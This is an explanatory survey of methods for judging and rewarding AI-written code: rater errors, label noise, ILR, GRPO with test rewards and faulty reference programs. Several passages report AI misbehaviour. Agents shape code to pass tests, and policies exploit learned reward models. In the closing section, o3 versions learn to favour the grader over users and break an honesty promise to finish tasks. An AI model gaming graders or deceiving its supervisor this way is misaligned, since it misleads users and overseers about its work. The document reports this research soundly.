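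Judges who run a program once will usually see if it crashes, produces a page with overlapping text or gives a wildly wrong answer. They can also find out that they trusted the code too much because of a comment or a familiar-looking line, since neither the comment nor the line's familiarity changes the output.

Rare inputs are different. If a fault affects a share $q$ of the inputs a program might receive, $n$ inputs chosen at random will expose it with probability

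$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, five runs have about a 5% chance of hitting the fault, and a rater would need 299 runs for a 95% chance. Testing likely trouble spots, such as an empty list or a tie, works far better than choosing inputs at random, but only if the rater thinks of the right case. In *BigCodeArena*, 72% of the 5,557 recorded sessions with a running page or game lasted 30 seconds or less, so a game that breaks on its third level would usually have received the same vote as one that doesn't.

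Users also can't tell how fast the code runs on large inputs, because nobody types a list of 100,000 items by hand. The sandbox stops long computations, which catches endless loops but also prevents users from testing a realistic load.

Security faults may never appear in normal use. A rater who tries the "/safedir" function on the obvious paths has more reason to trust it, even though it is still unsafe. Anyone who knows to try a path with two dots could have found the fault by reading the code.

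### Getting the program to run

Most of the effort in running code goes into preparation. A function copied out of a larger project may call other functions that the judge does not have. Gong and colleagues' agent has to import libraries and write stand-ins for missing parts before it can test anything, and even then about 16% of its test programs failed to run. Code for special hardware needs that hardware or a simulator.

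*BigCodeArena* keeps preparation manageable by restricting the programs. It instructs the models to write a single self-contained file that needs no keys for outside services, and its sandbox has 101 popular Python packages preinstalled. Votes on such programs are weak evidence about software that depends on a company's database or many other files.

When a program fails to start, the judge also has to decide whether the program or the sandbox caused the failure. For an automated version of the site, Zhuo and colleagues told the AI judge that an error might come from the sandbox, and that it must not penalise a program for the sandbox's limits. The judge then has to go back to reading the code, even though running it was supposed to help in these cases.

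Each repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, needs its own set-up before its code can run. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do this set-up for 489 problems reported in real projects. With up to 90 minutes per problem, the best agent prepared a fully satisfactory environment for 78% of them and the worst for 45%.

Some developers therefore avoid running the code. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each repository and write a weighted list of criteria. A second model then read the proposed changes and scored them against these criteria. The researchers compared the scores with test results for 7,291 changes. Some disagreements arose because the tests did not match the task, but in others the second model had missed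 a defect that stopped the code from running.

### Reading and running a whole repository

Guan and colleagues built SWE-Judge, which can search a project and run it, as OpenAI's 2025 code reviewer can. It uses Claude Opus 4.5 and works in the same environment as the agent it is judging. It reads the change, compares it with the project's official fix, and may run tests or write new ones. It gives separate scores for what it finds by reading the code and by running it.

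SWE-Judge matched human verdicts on 95.6% of a sample of code changes, and on 96.9% or more for the other kinds of work. Guan and colleagues also had people review 371 cases in which SWE-Judge disagreed with the fixed scripts that usually score such tasks, and they sided with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of them. The scripts often broke down or rejected valid solutions that differed from the expected one, and in 27% of the cases they were too lenient. Because the 371 cases were all disagreements, they don't show how often the scripts are wrong overall or how often both methods make the same mistake.

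SWE-Judge scored the agents' code both by running it and by reading it. When the agents had only to write the fix, with everything else provided, all six scored lower for running than for reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 57 for running and 68 for reading. When the agents also had to set up the project and write the tests, all six scored higher for running, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 for running and 61 for reading. Guan and colleagues attribute the low reading scores to agents often shaping their code to pass the tests. These tests were mostly the agents' own, although SWE-Judge improved the poor ones first. Running a program is therefore only as informative as the tests, and reading it can catch code that fits the tests too closely.

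In the longer task, SWE-Judge examined the code changes in every evaluation but ran tests in only 46% of them and wrote its own checking scripts in 35%.

SWE-Judge also depends heavily on the official fix. Without the fix, its reading scores rose by 18.4 points, which suggests that it overlooked many faults. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI agents rated code that converts neuroscience data. Without a reference solution, their ratings correlated with a person's at only about 0.25, compared with 0.61 between two people. Raters in RLHF seldom have a reference solution, because users mostly ask for programs that nobody has written yet.

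Evidence from running a program also doesn't determine how much each fault should count. A judge can establish that one program loads slowly and the other loses the user's last entry, but which one a particular user would rather have depends on that user's preferences. *Trace2Eval* (2026) had agents collect evidence by reading and running programs, then gave a judge the same scoring guide that people used. The judge's scores did not match people's closely enough, so it had to be given more specific scoring rules. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, compared five judges that could gather their own evidence and also found uneven gains on benchmarks of human preference.

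## Getting more out of unreliable comparisons

Developers still need human comparisons for programs they cannot run and for qualities they cannot judge by running the code. Some methods try to limit the damage from wrong comparisons. The simplest is to ask several raters about each pair and take the majority view.

If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the formula used earlier for the panels in CodePrefBench gives $3(0.7)^2 - 2(0.7)^3 = 0.784$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. But if something misleads all three, perhaps because the faulty program is neater, and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and the developers would do better to ask one person.

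Real datasets contain both kinds of pair. The table compares two groups of raters who are each right 70% of the time on average. The first group is right 70% of the time on every pair, while the second is right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Raters per pair | Majority right, no blind spot | Majority right, blind spot on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
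| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, eleven raters do better than an unlimited crowd because a small panel still gets some of the blind-spot pairs right by luck. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of voters grows. If shared influences never push voters' chance of being right below 50%, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

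When AI models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Similarly, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that averaging AI judges' scores suppresses the errors on which the judges differ but cannot correct the ones they all make.

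Programmers share errors too. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently and found that they did not (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). If programmers working separately make the same mistakes, raters with the same training may well miss the same bugs.

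### Marks on every line

A majority vote counts a beginner's opinion as much as an expert's. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, instead weight raters by their reliability. They also collect more detail than a preference label contains by having several people mark each line of a program as correct or wrong, and they combine the marks using Bayesian inference.

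Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ marks a line correctly. The method assumes that this is the same for good and bad lines, and that a line is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone has looked at it. The probability $P$ that the line is correct then follows from

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i \epsilon_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ marked the line correct and −1 if they marked it wrong. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time marks a line wrong, and two who are right 60% of the time mark it correct. Their odds are 9, 1.5 and 1.5, so the odds that the line is correct are $1.5 \times 1.5 / 9 = 0.25$, which makes $P$ 20%. The expert outweighs the majority. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the method reads their marks backwards.

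The program's reward is the share of its lines with $P$ above 0.5. Reinforcement learning uses this reward directly, without a reward model.

Wong and Tan estimate each rater's reliability, $p_i$, with 19 test questions whose answers they already know. A right answer raises the estimate and a wrong one lowers it. Taken literally, the published formula would move a rater to 0% or 100% after one test question, because it treats the known answer as certain and takes the logarithm of infinite odds. The working system presumably used a finite step. After the test questions, the system keeps adjusting the estimate according to whether the rater agrees with the pooled verdict.

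That last step can lower the estimated reliability of a rater who was right. Suppose three raters each have an estimated reliability of 70%, and two mark a faulty line correct while the third marks it wrong. Pooling their marks gives a 70% probability that the line is correct. With the settings Wong and Tan used, the update then lowers the third rater's reliability to 50%, which gives their marks no weight, and raises that of the other two to about 84%.

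The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If ten raters who are each 70% reliable all mark a line correct, the formula gives a 99.98% probability that it is correct. But if they all relied on the same misleading comment, they provide little more evidence than one rater would, and the true probability is close to 70%.

#### What the method achieved

Wong and Tan trained 17 open models with up to 15 billion parameters. For each model, ten students, from beginners to experts, marked programs for 15 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Wong and Tan tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, the sources of the correctness pairs in CodePrefBench. The share of single attempts that passed the tests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points on each. With 100 attempts per exercise, the share of exercises solved at least once rose by 1.2 points on HumanEval, or about two of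 its 164 exercises, and by 0.6 points on MBPP.

On single attempts, eight of the 17 models improved on HumanEval and nine on MBPP. InCoder-6B gained the most, rising from 7.0% to 8.6% on HumanEval, while one version of StarCoder2 fell from 20.2% to 19.4%. Wong and Tan describe the gains as modest and blame the small amount of feedback. They compared each model only with its earlier version, so the results do not show whether Bayesian pooling did better than a simple vote would have.

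The reward may be part of the problem. A ten-line program with one fatal mistake scores 0.9, and padding it with ten harmless lines raises the score to 0.95. Some faults also have no line to mark, as when a median function never handles lists of even length but every line in it is correct for lists of odd length.

Even where a fault is in the code, careful raters can disagree about which line contains it. Wong and Tan give the example of a function for the highest common factor of two numbers, whose loop contains these lines:

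```python
c = a
b = a % b
a = b
```

The function almost always returns 0, because the second line overwrites b before its old value is saved. It can be fixed by changing the first and third lines, so that c holds the old b, or by changing the second and third. Two raters with different fixes in mind would mark different lines, and the method would count their disagreement as an error by one of them.

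### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

How much pooling is needed depends on how much damage wrong labels do. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of chat preferences, and trained two small reward models on the result. For the model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed. For the model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%.

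These results fit the earlier algebra fairly well. By that algebra, random flips at rate $e$ multiply the reward gap on a close pair by about $1 - 2e$, so the gap would halve at $e = 0.25$, between the two measured values.

The smaller model's accuracy at ranking test pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who watched only accuracy could miss the corruption. A smaller gap is not always harmful, since the developer can compensate with a smaller $\beta$ if all gaps shrink equally. But Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. At 50% corruption, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, yet the scores the model gave them rose with every increase in the number of candidates. The model's scores for answers had also become more closely correlated with their length.

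Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment measures how much agreement with the raters was lost. It could not detect mistakes that the raters already shared.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found that with 33.6% of 300,000 labels wrong at random, larger models still improved along the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though the theory predicts this only with more comparisons.

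#### Raters who did not notice the swap

Wu's paper takes its title from a separate experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chat answers. For four of these pairs, the next page presented the answer the rater had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. The raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four.

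In 21% of the swapped trials, the rater gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, the reasons fitted their original choice, so they still remembered something about it even though they did not object to the swap.

The experiment suggests that asking raters to explain a label is a poor way to find recording errors. Wu cites one such error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data months after release. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because an ordinary labelling site would already have stored the first choice. The experiment's page also showed only one answer, whereas professional sites often keep both in view, and nobody has repeated the experiment with code.

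#### Errors with a pattern

Randomly reversed labels do less damage than reversed labels on close pairs. When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the smaller model changed its ranking of 20% of the test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the model changed its ranking of 40%. Training gives most weight to pairs that the model cannot yet separate, so wrong labels on those pairs matter more. Two programs that look equally good, one of them with a hidden fault, would often make such a pair.

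*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length. It tested ordinary DPO, a variant called Dr.DPO meant to tolerate wrong labels, and its own method, GAPO. The percentages show how often each trained model ranked a pair correctly.

| | Original labels | 10% flipped at random | 40% flipped at random | 10% flipped by length | 40% flipped by length |
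|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 58.8% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels based on length reduced ordinary DPO's accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Both alternatives tolerated a small amount of patterned error, but with 20% of labels wrong, Dr.DPO's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

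Robust DPO, the repair for random flips in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, can make a shared error worse. In the median example, 60% of raters prefer the wrong program. If the developers assume a flip rate of 20%, the correction treats the true preference as

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.67$$

and the wrong program's lead in reward grows from 0.41 to 0.69. The formula cannot tell a majority weakened by slips from a majority that is mistaken.

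Some consistent errors are harmless, though. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in how raters used a graded scale left a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark between 64.7% and 67.3%, close to its normal level. Such a shift changes how strongly raters seem to prefer an answer but mostly preserves the ranking of the answers.

### Replacing the demonstrations

All of these methods use comparisons to adjust a model that has already learned from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain mistakes, the model starts out imitating them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), works in rounds:

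1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat the demonstrations it has seen.
3. Ask a rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lost the comparison, up to a set share of the dataset (15% in most of the experiments).
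5. Train a new model on the revised demonstrations, then start again.

A mistaken comparison puts one bad example into a large dataset. Later rounds can take it out again.

#### A small model in the rater's place

To measure the effect of bad supervision, Ye and colleagues needed tasks with known answers and a supervisor who often gets them wrong. For coding, they used BIRD, a set of database questions that a model must answer by writing SQL queries. They trained Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on correct queries and then had it answer new questions. Its answers, many of them wrong, stood in for human demonstrations.

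A second copy of the same small model served as the rater. It learned to choose between correct queries and worse ones written by half-trained versions of the first copy. The model being trained was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the team scored its queries by running them on test databases.

This set-up imitates one important feature of human supervision. The demonstrator and the rater come from the same model, so the rater may be unable to judge a query that the demonstrator cannot write correctly. But the rater learned from the small model's mistakes and then had to judge the large model's, which may look more polished.

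#### Results against DPO

ILR improved the SQL model more than DPO did, although the paper gives these results only as a chart, with accuracies between 36% and 44%. For a set of school mathematics problems, where Gemma 2B supervised a model with 7 billion parameters, it prints the accuracy after each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
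| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO finished slightly behind ordinary DPO. Two other versions designed to handle noise finished at 34.6% and 35.3%. Ye and colleagues point out that these methods assume that preference labels are flipped at random, whereas their small model's mistakes are systematic. They also added some of ILR's components to DPO, such as comparing new answers with the original demonstrations, but this barely helped.

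The team repeated the experiment with human raters on 1,000 general requests, none specifically about code. The raters had about 30 seconds per comparison and could not look anything up. ILR again improved the model and did better than DPO over two rounds.

#### Why DPO did worse

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a trade-off in setting $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With unreliable comparisons, a small penalty lets the model exploit errors in the labels. A large penalty prevents this but also stops the model from unlearning mistakes it picked up from its demonstrations. When the team supplied perfect comparisons, DPO worked well, especially with a small penalty.

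The earlier formula for the ideal policy shows the conflict. Suppose the demonstrations have taught a model to write a wrong program nine times out of ten, and 60% of labels favour the correct one. Ideal training raises the share of correct programs from 10% to only 14% with $\beta = 1$, but to about 86% with $\beta = 0.1$. Yet $\beta = 0.1$ does equal damage in the median example, where the model starts out mostly right and the labels favour the wrong program, so no single setting corrects the first case and protects the second.

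ILR avoids a penalty on drift because it trains a new model each time. The comparisons can improve the data even when they are poor. Let $a$ be the share of demonstrations that are correct, $b$ the share of the model's answers that are correct, and $q$ the chance that the rater picks the correct one when only one is. If these are independent and the rater's choice always stands, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

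$$(1-a)\,b\,q - a\,(1-b)(1-q)$$

With $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.4$ and $q = 0.6$, the share rises from 30% to 39.6%. With $q = 0.4$, as for the raters with a blind spot, it still rises slightly, to 30.4%, because the model's answers are already better than the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues found that models trained on the small model's answers became more accurate than the small model.

That arithmetic is too optimistic. It implies that developers could skip the comparisons and replace demonstrations with the model's own answers. When the team tried this, performance fell on every task. They suggest that the model may deteriorate when it trains on its own unfiltered output.

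This evidence comes from DPO, not from RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO can also still work with comparisons from a weak model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* describes a training method that gives the most weight to a weak model's most confident comparisons. Using 20% of the human labels, this did better than ordinary DPO with all of them. But that work aims to match human preferences, and the developers in CodePrefBench were often confident even when they had missed security differences in code.

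### Faults that few or no raters can see

How far each method can help depends on how many raters notice the fault:

| | Random slips | A few raters see the fault | No rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | helps | usually outvotes them | no help |
| Weighting by reliability | helps | helps if the test questions contain such faults | no help |
| Robust DPO | helps if the flip rate is about right | can enlarge the error | can enlarge the error |
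| ILR | should help | helps if the comparisons still favour correct answers often enough | helps only if the model makes the mistake less often than the demonstrators |

Weighting can be improved most where a few raters see the fault. Wong and Tan give each rater a single reliability score, so a security specialist who is average at finding other bugs gets an average weight. A company could include path checks like the "/safedir" example in its test questions and estimate each rater's reliability on security separately. This works only for kinds of fault that someone at the company already knows about.

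ILR can remove a fault that no rater sees if the model's answers contain it less often than the demonstrations do and look at least as good. If the model's faulty answers are neater than its correct ones, the comparisons will put more of the faulty answers into the data.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on a related family of methods, in which a strong model reads weak answers and writes better ones. In their theory, the model has to infer its task from the weak answers. Suppose the demonstrations for the function that removes repeats mostly use lists already in ascending order. They fit both "keep the original order" and "sort the result", and a model that gives the second reading a 20% chance will write sorting functions for about a fifth of its new answers. Collecting more answers produced in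 the same way does not change that share. Somerstep and colleagues show that an idealised procedure could recover the right task by correcting for how the weak answers go wrong, but it needs strong assumptions about the form of those errors, and they say it may be impractical for real language models.

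## Using test results instead of human labels

If developers can run a program against reliable tests, they don't need a rater to tell them whether it works. They can turn the test results into a reward and train the policy on it, without preference labels or a reward model.

Researchers first used tests to measure models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, one of the sources of CodePrefBench's correctness pairs. Older measures compared a program's text with a reference solution, which penalised correct programs that took a different approach. HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes the exercise's unit tests.

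### From a test run to a better policy

Turning this measurement into training takes five steps:

1. The policy writes several programs for the same problem.
2. A sandbox runs each program on the problem's tests and stops any that take too long.
3. Each program earns a reward, for instance 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
4. The training code compares each reward with the average for the group.
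5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better programs more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the cycle starts again.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a model to reason, uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last two steps. If a group of $G$ answers earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

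$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If four of 16 programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

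The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function moves any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ to the nearest limit, which removes the incentive to make a good answer much more probable in a single update. The last term is the drift penalty used in RLHF. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit the total.

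Automated checks can grade answers at a scale that human raters could not match. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, using 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic. One developer would need about 300,000 hours to judge those answers in pairs, at the 6.8 minutes that a correctness label took in CodePrefBench.

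### Preference pairs from passing and failing programs

Test results can also supply the labels for DPO. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected problems and tests from websites such as LeetCode and had a model write eight answers to each problem. They ran the answers on the tests, then picked one passing and one failing program at random as the chosen and rejected answers. This gave about 3,000 pairs. The table compares three models' HumanEval scores after DPO with their scores after imitating only the passing programs.

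| | Before | Imitating passing programs | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 82.9% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 39.0% | 36.0% | 42.7% |

CodeQwen's gain amounts to eight of the 164 exercises. The model also improved on HumanEval+, which has many more tests, from 77.4% to 82.9%. Across the three models and four benchmarks, imitating the passing programs raised one score, lowered nine and left two unchanged, which contradicts Miao and colleagues' claim that it helped as well. The failing programs therefore seem to matter a good deal.

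It also helps if the model learns from its own mistakes. After training on pairs written by CodeQwen rather than its own, DeepSeek-Coder scored lower than it had before training on three of the four benchmarks.

Miao and colleagues argue that DPO makes finer distinctions than a fixed reward. One common rule gives a program +1 for passing, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Programs that fail in the same way therefore get the same reward, but DPO can score them differently. In one example, a function must return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One faulty program adds up the digits but swaps the two answers. Another checks whether the number itself is odd instead. DPO scores the first program 1.05 higher, and a programmer would probably agree, because swapping the answers back fixes it. But the first program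 is wrong for every list, while the second is right for about half of all numbers with two or more digits, so a reward for the share of tests passed would favour the second.

Their other example is less convincing because the two programs return the same value for every number. DPO scores one of them 0.74 higher, but that difference can only reflect how the code is written.

### What DeepSeek left to preference labels

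DeepSeek chose rules over learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit learned models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The rules gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the right format, which required the reasoning to be between two markers. On a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

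The rules did not cover readability, and R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So DeepSeek started training its main model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also rewarded the model for the share of words in the right language, although this slightly lowered the model's performance.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with these rewards could lead the policy to exploit them. The preference labels came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. The model judged each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. It also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model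 could not simply learn to favour long ones. None of the questions was a reasoning task, so these labels were never used to judge whether a program was correct.

Two works from 2026 divide the task in much the same way. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* runs code against tests in a sandbox and compares answers with a known solution when one exists. For search tasks, where many different answers can be good, it trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on preference pairs. *What Broke & Why*, a book of practical lessons on such training, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can and to keep learned rewards for qualities such as general helpfulness. It points out that a test gives the same code the same score every time and that a model cannot raise that score through flattery. The book also says these checks require almost no resources, which is true of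 short exercises but not of large projects that take hours to set up.

### Rewarding fast programs

Tests can reward speed as well as correctness, as long as only correct programs can earn the speed bonus. Otherwise a program that is supposed to remove repeats from a list could earn the bonus by returning the list unchanged, which takes almost no time.

Take the three versions of that function from earlier. Version A is wrong, version B is correct but slow, and version C is correct and fast. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing all the tests, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 that depends on the share of the group's other correct programs it beats on a long list. GRPO then gives these advantages:

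| | Reward | Advantage in a group of A, B and C | Advantage in a group of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | −1.34 | |
| Version B | 1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Version C | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1 |

While the model still writes version A, training makes both correct versions, B and C, more probable. Once the model stops writing A, training moves it from B to C, the faster version. Without the speed bonus, B and C would earn the same reward, and the model would never learn to prefer C.

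The size of the bonus makes no difference in the second group. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a gap of 0.5 into advantages of 1 and −1, and it does the same to a gap of 0.001. If the bonus were based on measured running time, two identical programs whose times differed by chance would also get 1 and −1. These errors would tend to cancel over many groups, but they would slow training. This is a good reason to count instructions instead, as *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* does.

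### How many tests are enough

A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs has a 67% chance of passing all of 20 random tests and about a 2% chance of passing all of 200.

The number of tests affects how often training rewards faulty code. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, another 10% are wrong on 2% of inputs, and the rest fail almost any test. If a program must pass every test to earn a reward, about 40% of the rewarded programs are faulty with 20 tests, compared with fewer than 2% with 200 tests.

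Developers could also draw new random tests each time they score a program. The faulty program would then earn an average reward of 0.67, while the correct one would always earn 1. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would multiply the odds in favour of the correct program by about 28. If they keep using the same 20 tests and those miss the fault, both programs earn 1 every time, and further training cannot separate them.

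New tests need expected outputs, though, and random inputs rarely include special cases such as an empty list. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with EvalPlus, the tool that produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The team asked ChatGPT for about 30 awkward inputs per exercise, then made many more by altering these, for example by repeating an item in a list or adding 1 to a number. A reference program supplied the expected outputs. For about half of the exercises, the team also wrote rules to exclude inputs the function wasn't meant to handle.

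This raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764, and nearly all models' scores fell:

| | Original tests | EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

So 20 of the 145 exercises that GPT-4 seemed to have solved were wrong. Phind-CodeLlama also moved from below ChatGPT to above it in the ranking. One of ChatGPT's wrong programs turned a sorted list into a set, the same mistake as in version A, and the original tests did not catch it. These models are long out of date, but developers who train on a handful of tests per problem would still reward wrong programs like these.

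Liu, Xia and colleagues found that about 16 tests per exercise gave almost the same results as the full 764, with GPT-4 scoring 78.0%. Tests chosen to make the reference program follow every branch of its code left GPT-4 at 86.0%, close to its original score, while tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs brought it down to 78.7%. In training, where the sandbox may run millions of programs, a small set chosen this way would save a lot of computing time.

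### When the reference program is wrong

Taking expected outputs from a reference program works only if that program is correct. Liu, Xia and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow. One program for validating dates rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. The team rewrote all the reference programs before using them.

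When the reference is faulty, adding tests makes the reward worse because correct programs become more likely to fail. If the reference is wrong on 2% of inputs, a correct program has a 67% chance of agreeing with it on 20 random tests, but only a 2% chance on 200. A program with the same fault as the reference always passes, so training teaches the model to reproduce the fault.

Farrag's November 2026 audit found further faults in the programs used in the study of AI reviewers described earlier. Of the 164 HumanEval reference programs, 17 failed stronger tests, as did 8 of the 91 from MBPP. Farrag then compared these and four other suspect reference programs with their written tasks, and confirmed faults in 18 of the 29. In eight of the others the task was ambiguous, and in three the tests expected the wrong output. The MBPP tests supplied with the programs defined their checks but never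 ran them, so 252 programs with deliberate bugs had passed. All 252 failed once Farrag ran the checks.

Farrag's audit missed faults as well. Another 79 programs passed it but later proved wrong on valid inputs, often after an AI reviewer had rejected them and named the problem. Many were Java translations with errors that do not occur in Python, such as numbers growing too large for their type. In 29 of the 79, the only fault appeared at such a numeric limit, and many developers would forgive it.

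Some tasks were inconsistent. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and it gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5. The factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5, so a model that solved the task as stated would fail that test.

These are short exercises that researchers have studied for years. Problems that a company collects in bulk for training have probably been checked less, so it would be worth paying a skilled programmer to occasionally review programs that look correct but fail the tests.

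### Passing tests without doing the task

Models trained on test results sometimes find ways to pass the tests without doing what the user asked. Better tests leave fewer ways to do this, but training can also give a model a more general habit of working out what will get a high score from a grader (any automatic process that scores the model's output).

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to help the user whenever the grader and the user want the same thing. The team therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which graders and users want different things. One copy learned, for example, that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another,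 and the other copy learned the reverse. If the copies then write different code, each favoring the style it learned that graders reward, their beliefs about the grader must be influencing the code they write.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly favored the grader over users and developers. When the choice was only between users and developers, their preferences changed much less.

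In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

On evaluations designed to bring out the habit, two of the o3 versions chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. This rate does not show how often released models cheat on tests, because the evaluations deliberately made the grader's preferences conflict with the user's, and OpenAI had not given these versions the safety training that its products receive. The method can also miss the habit in newer models. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

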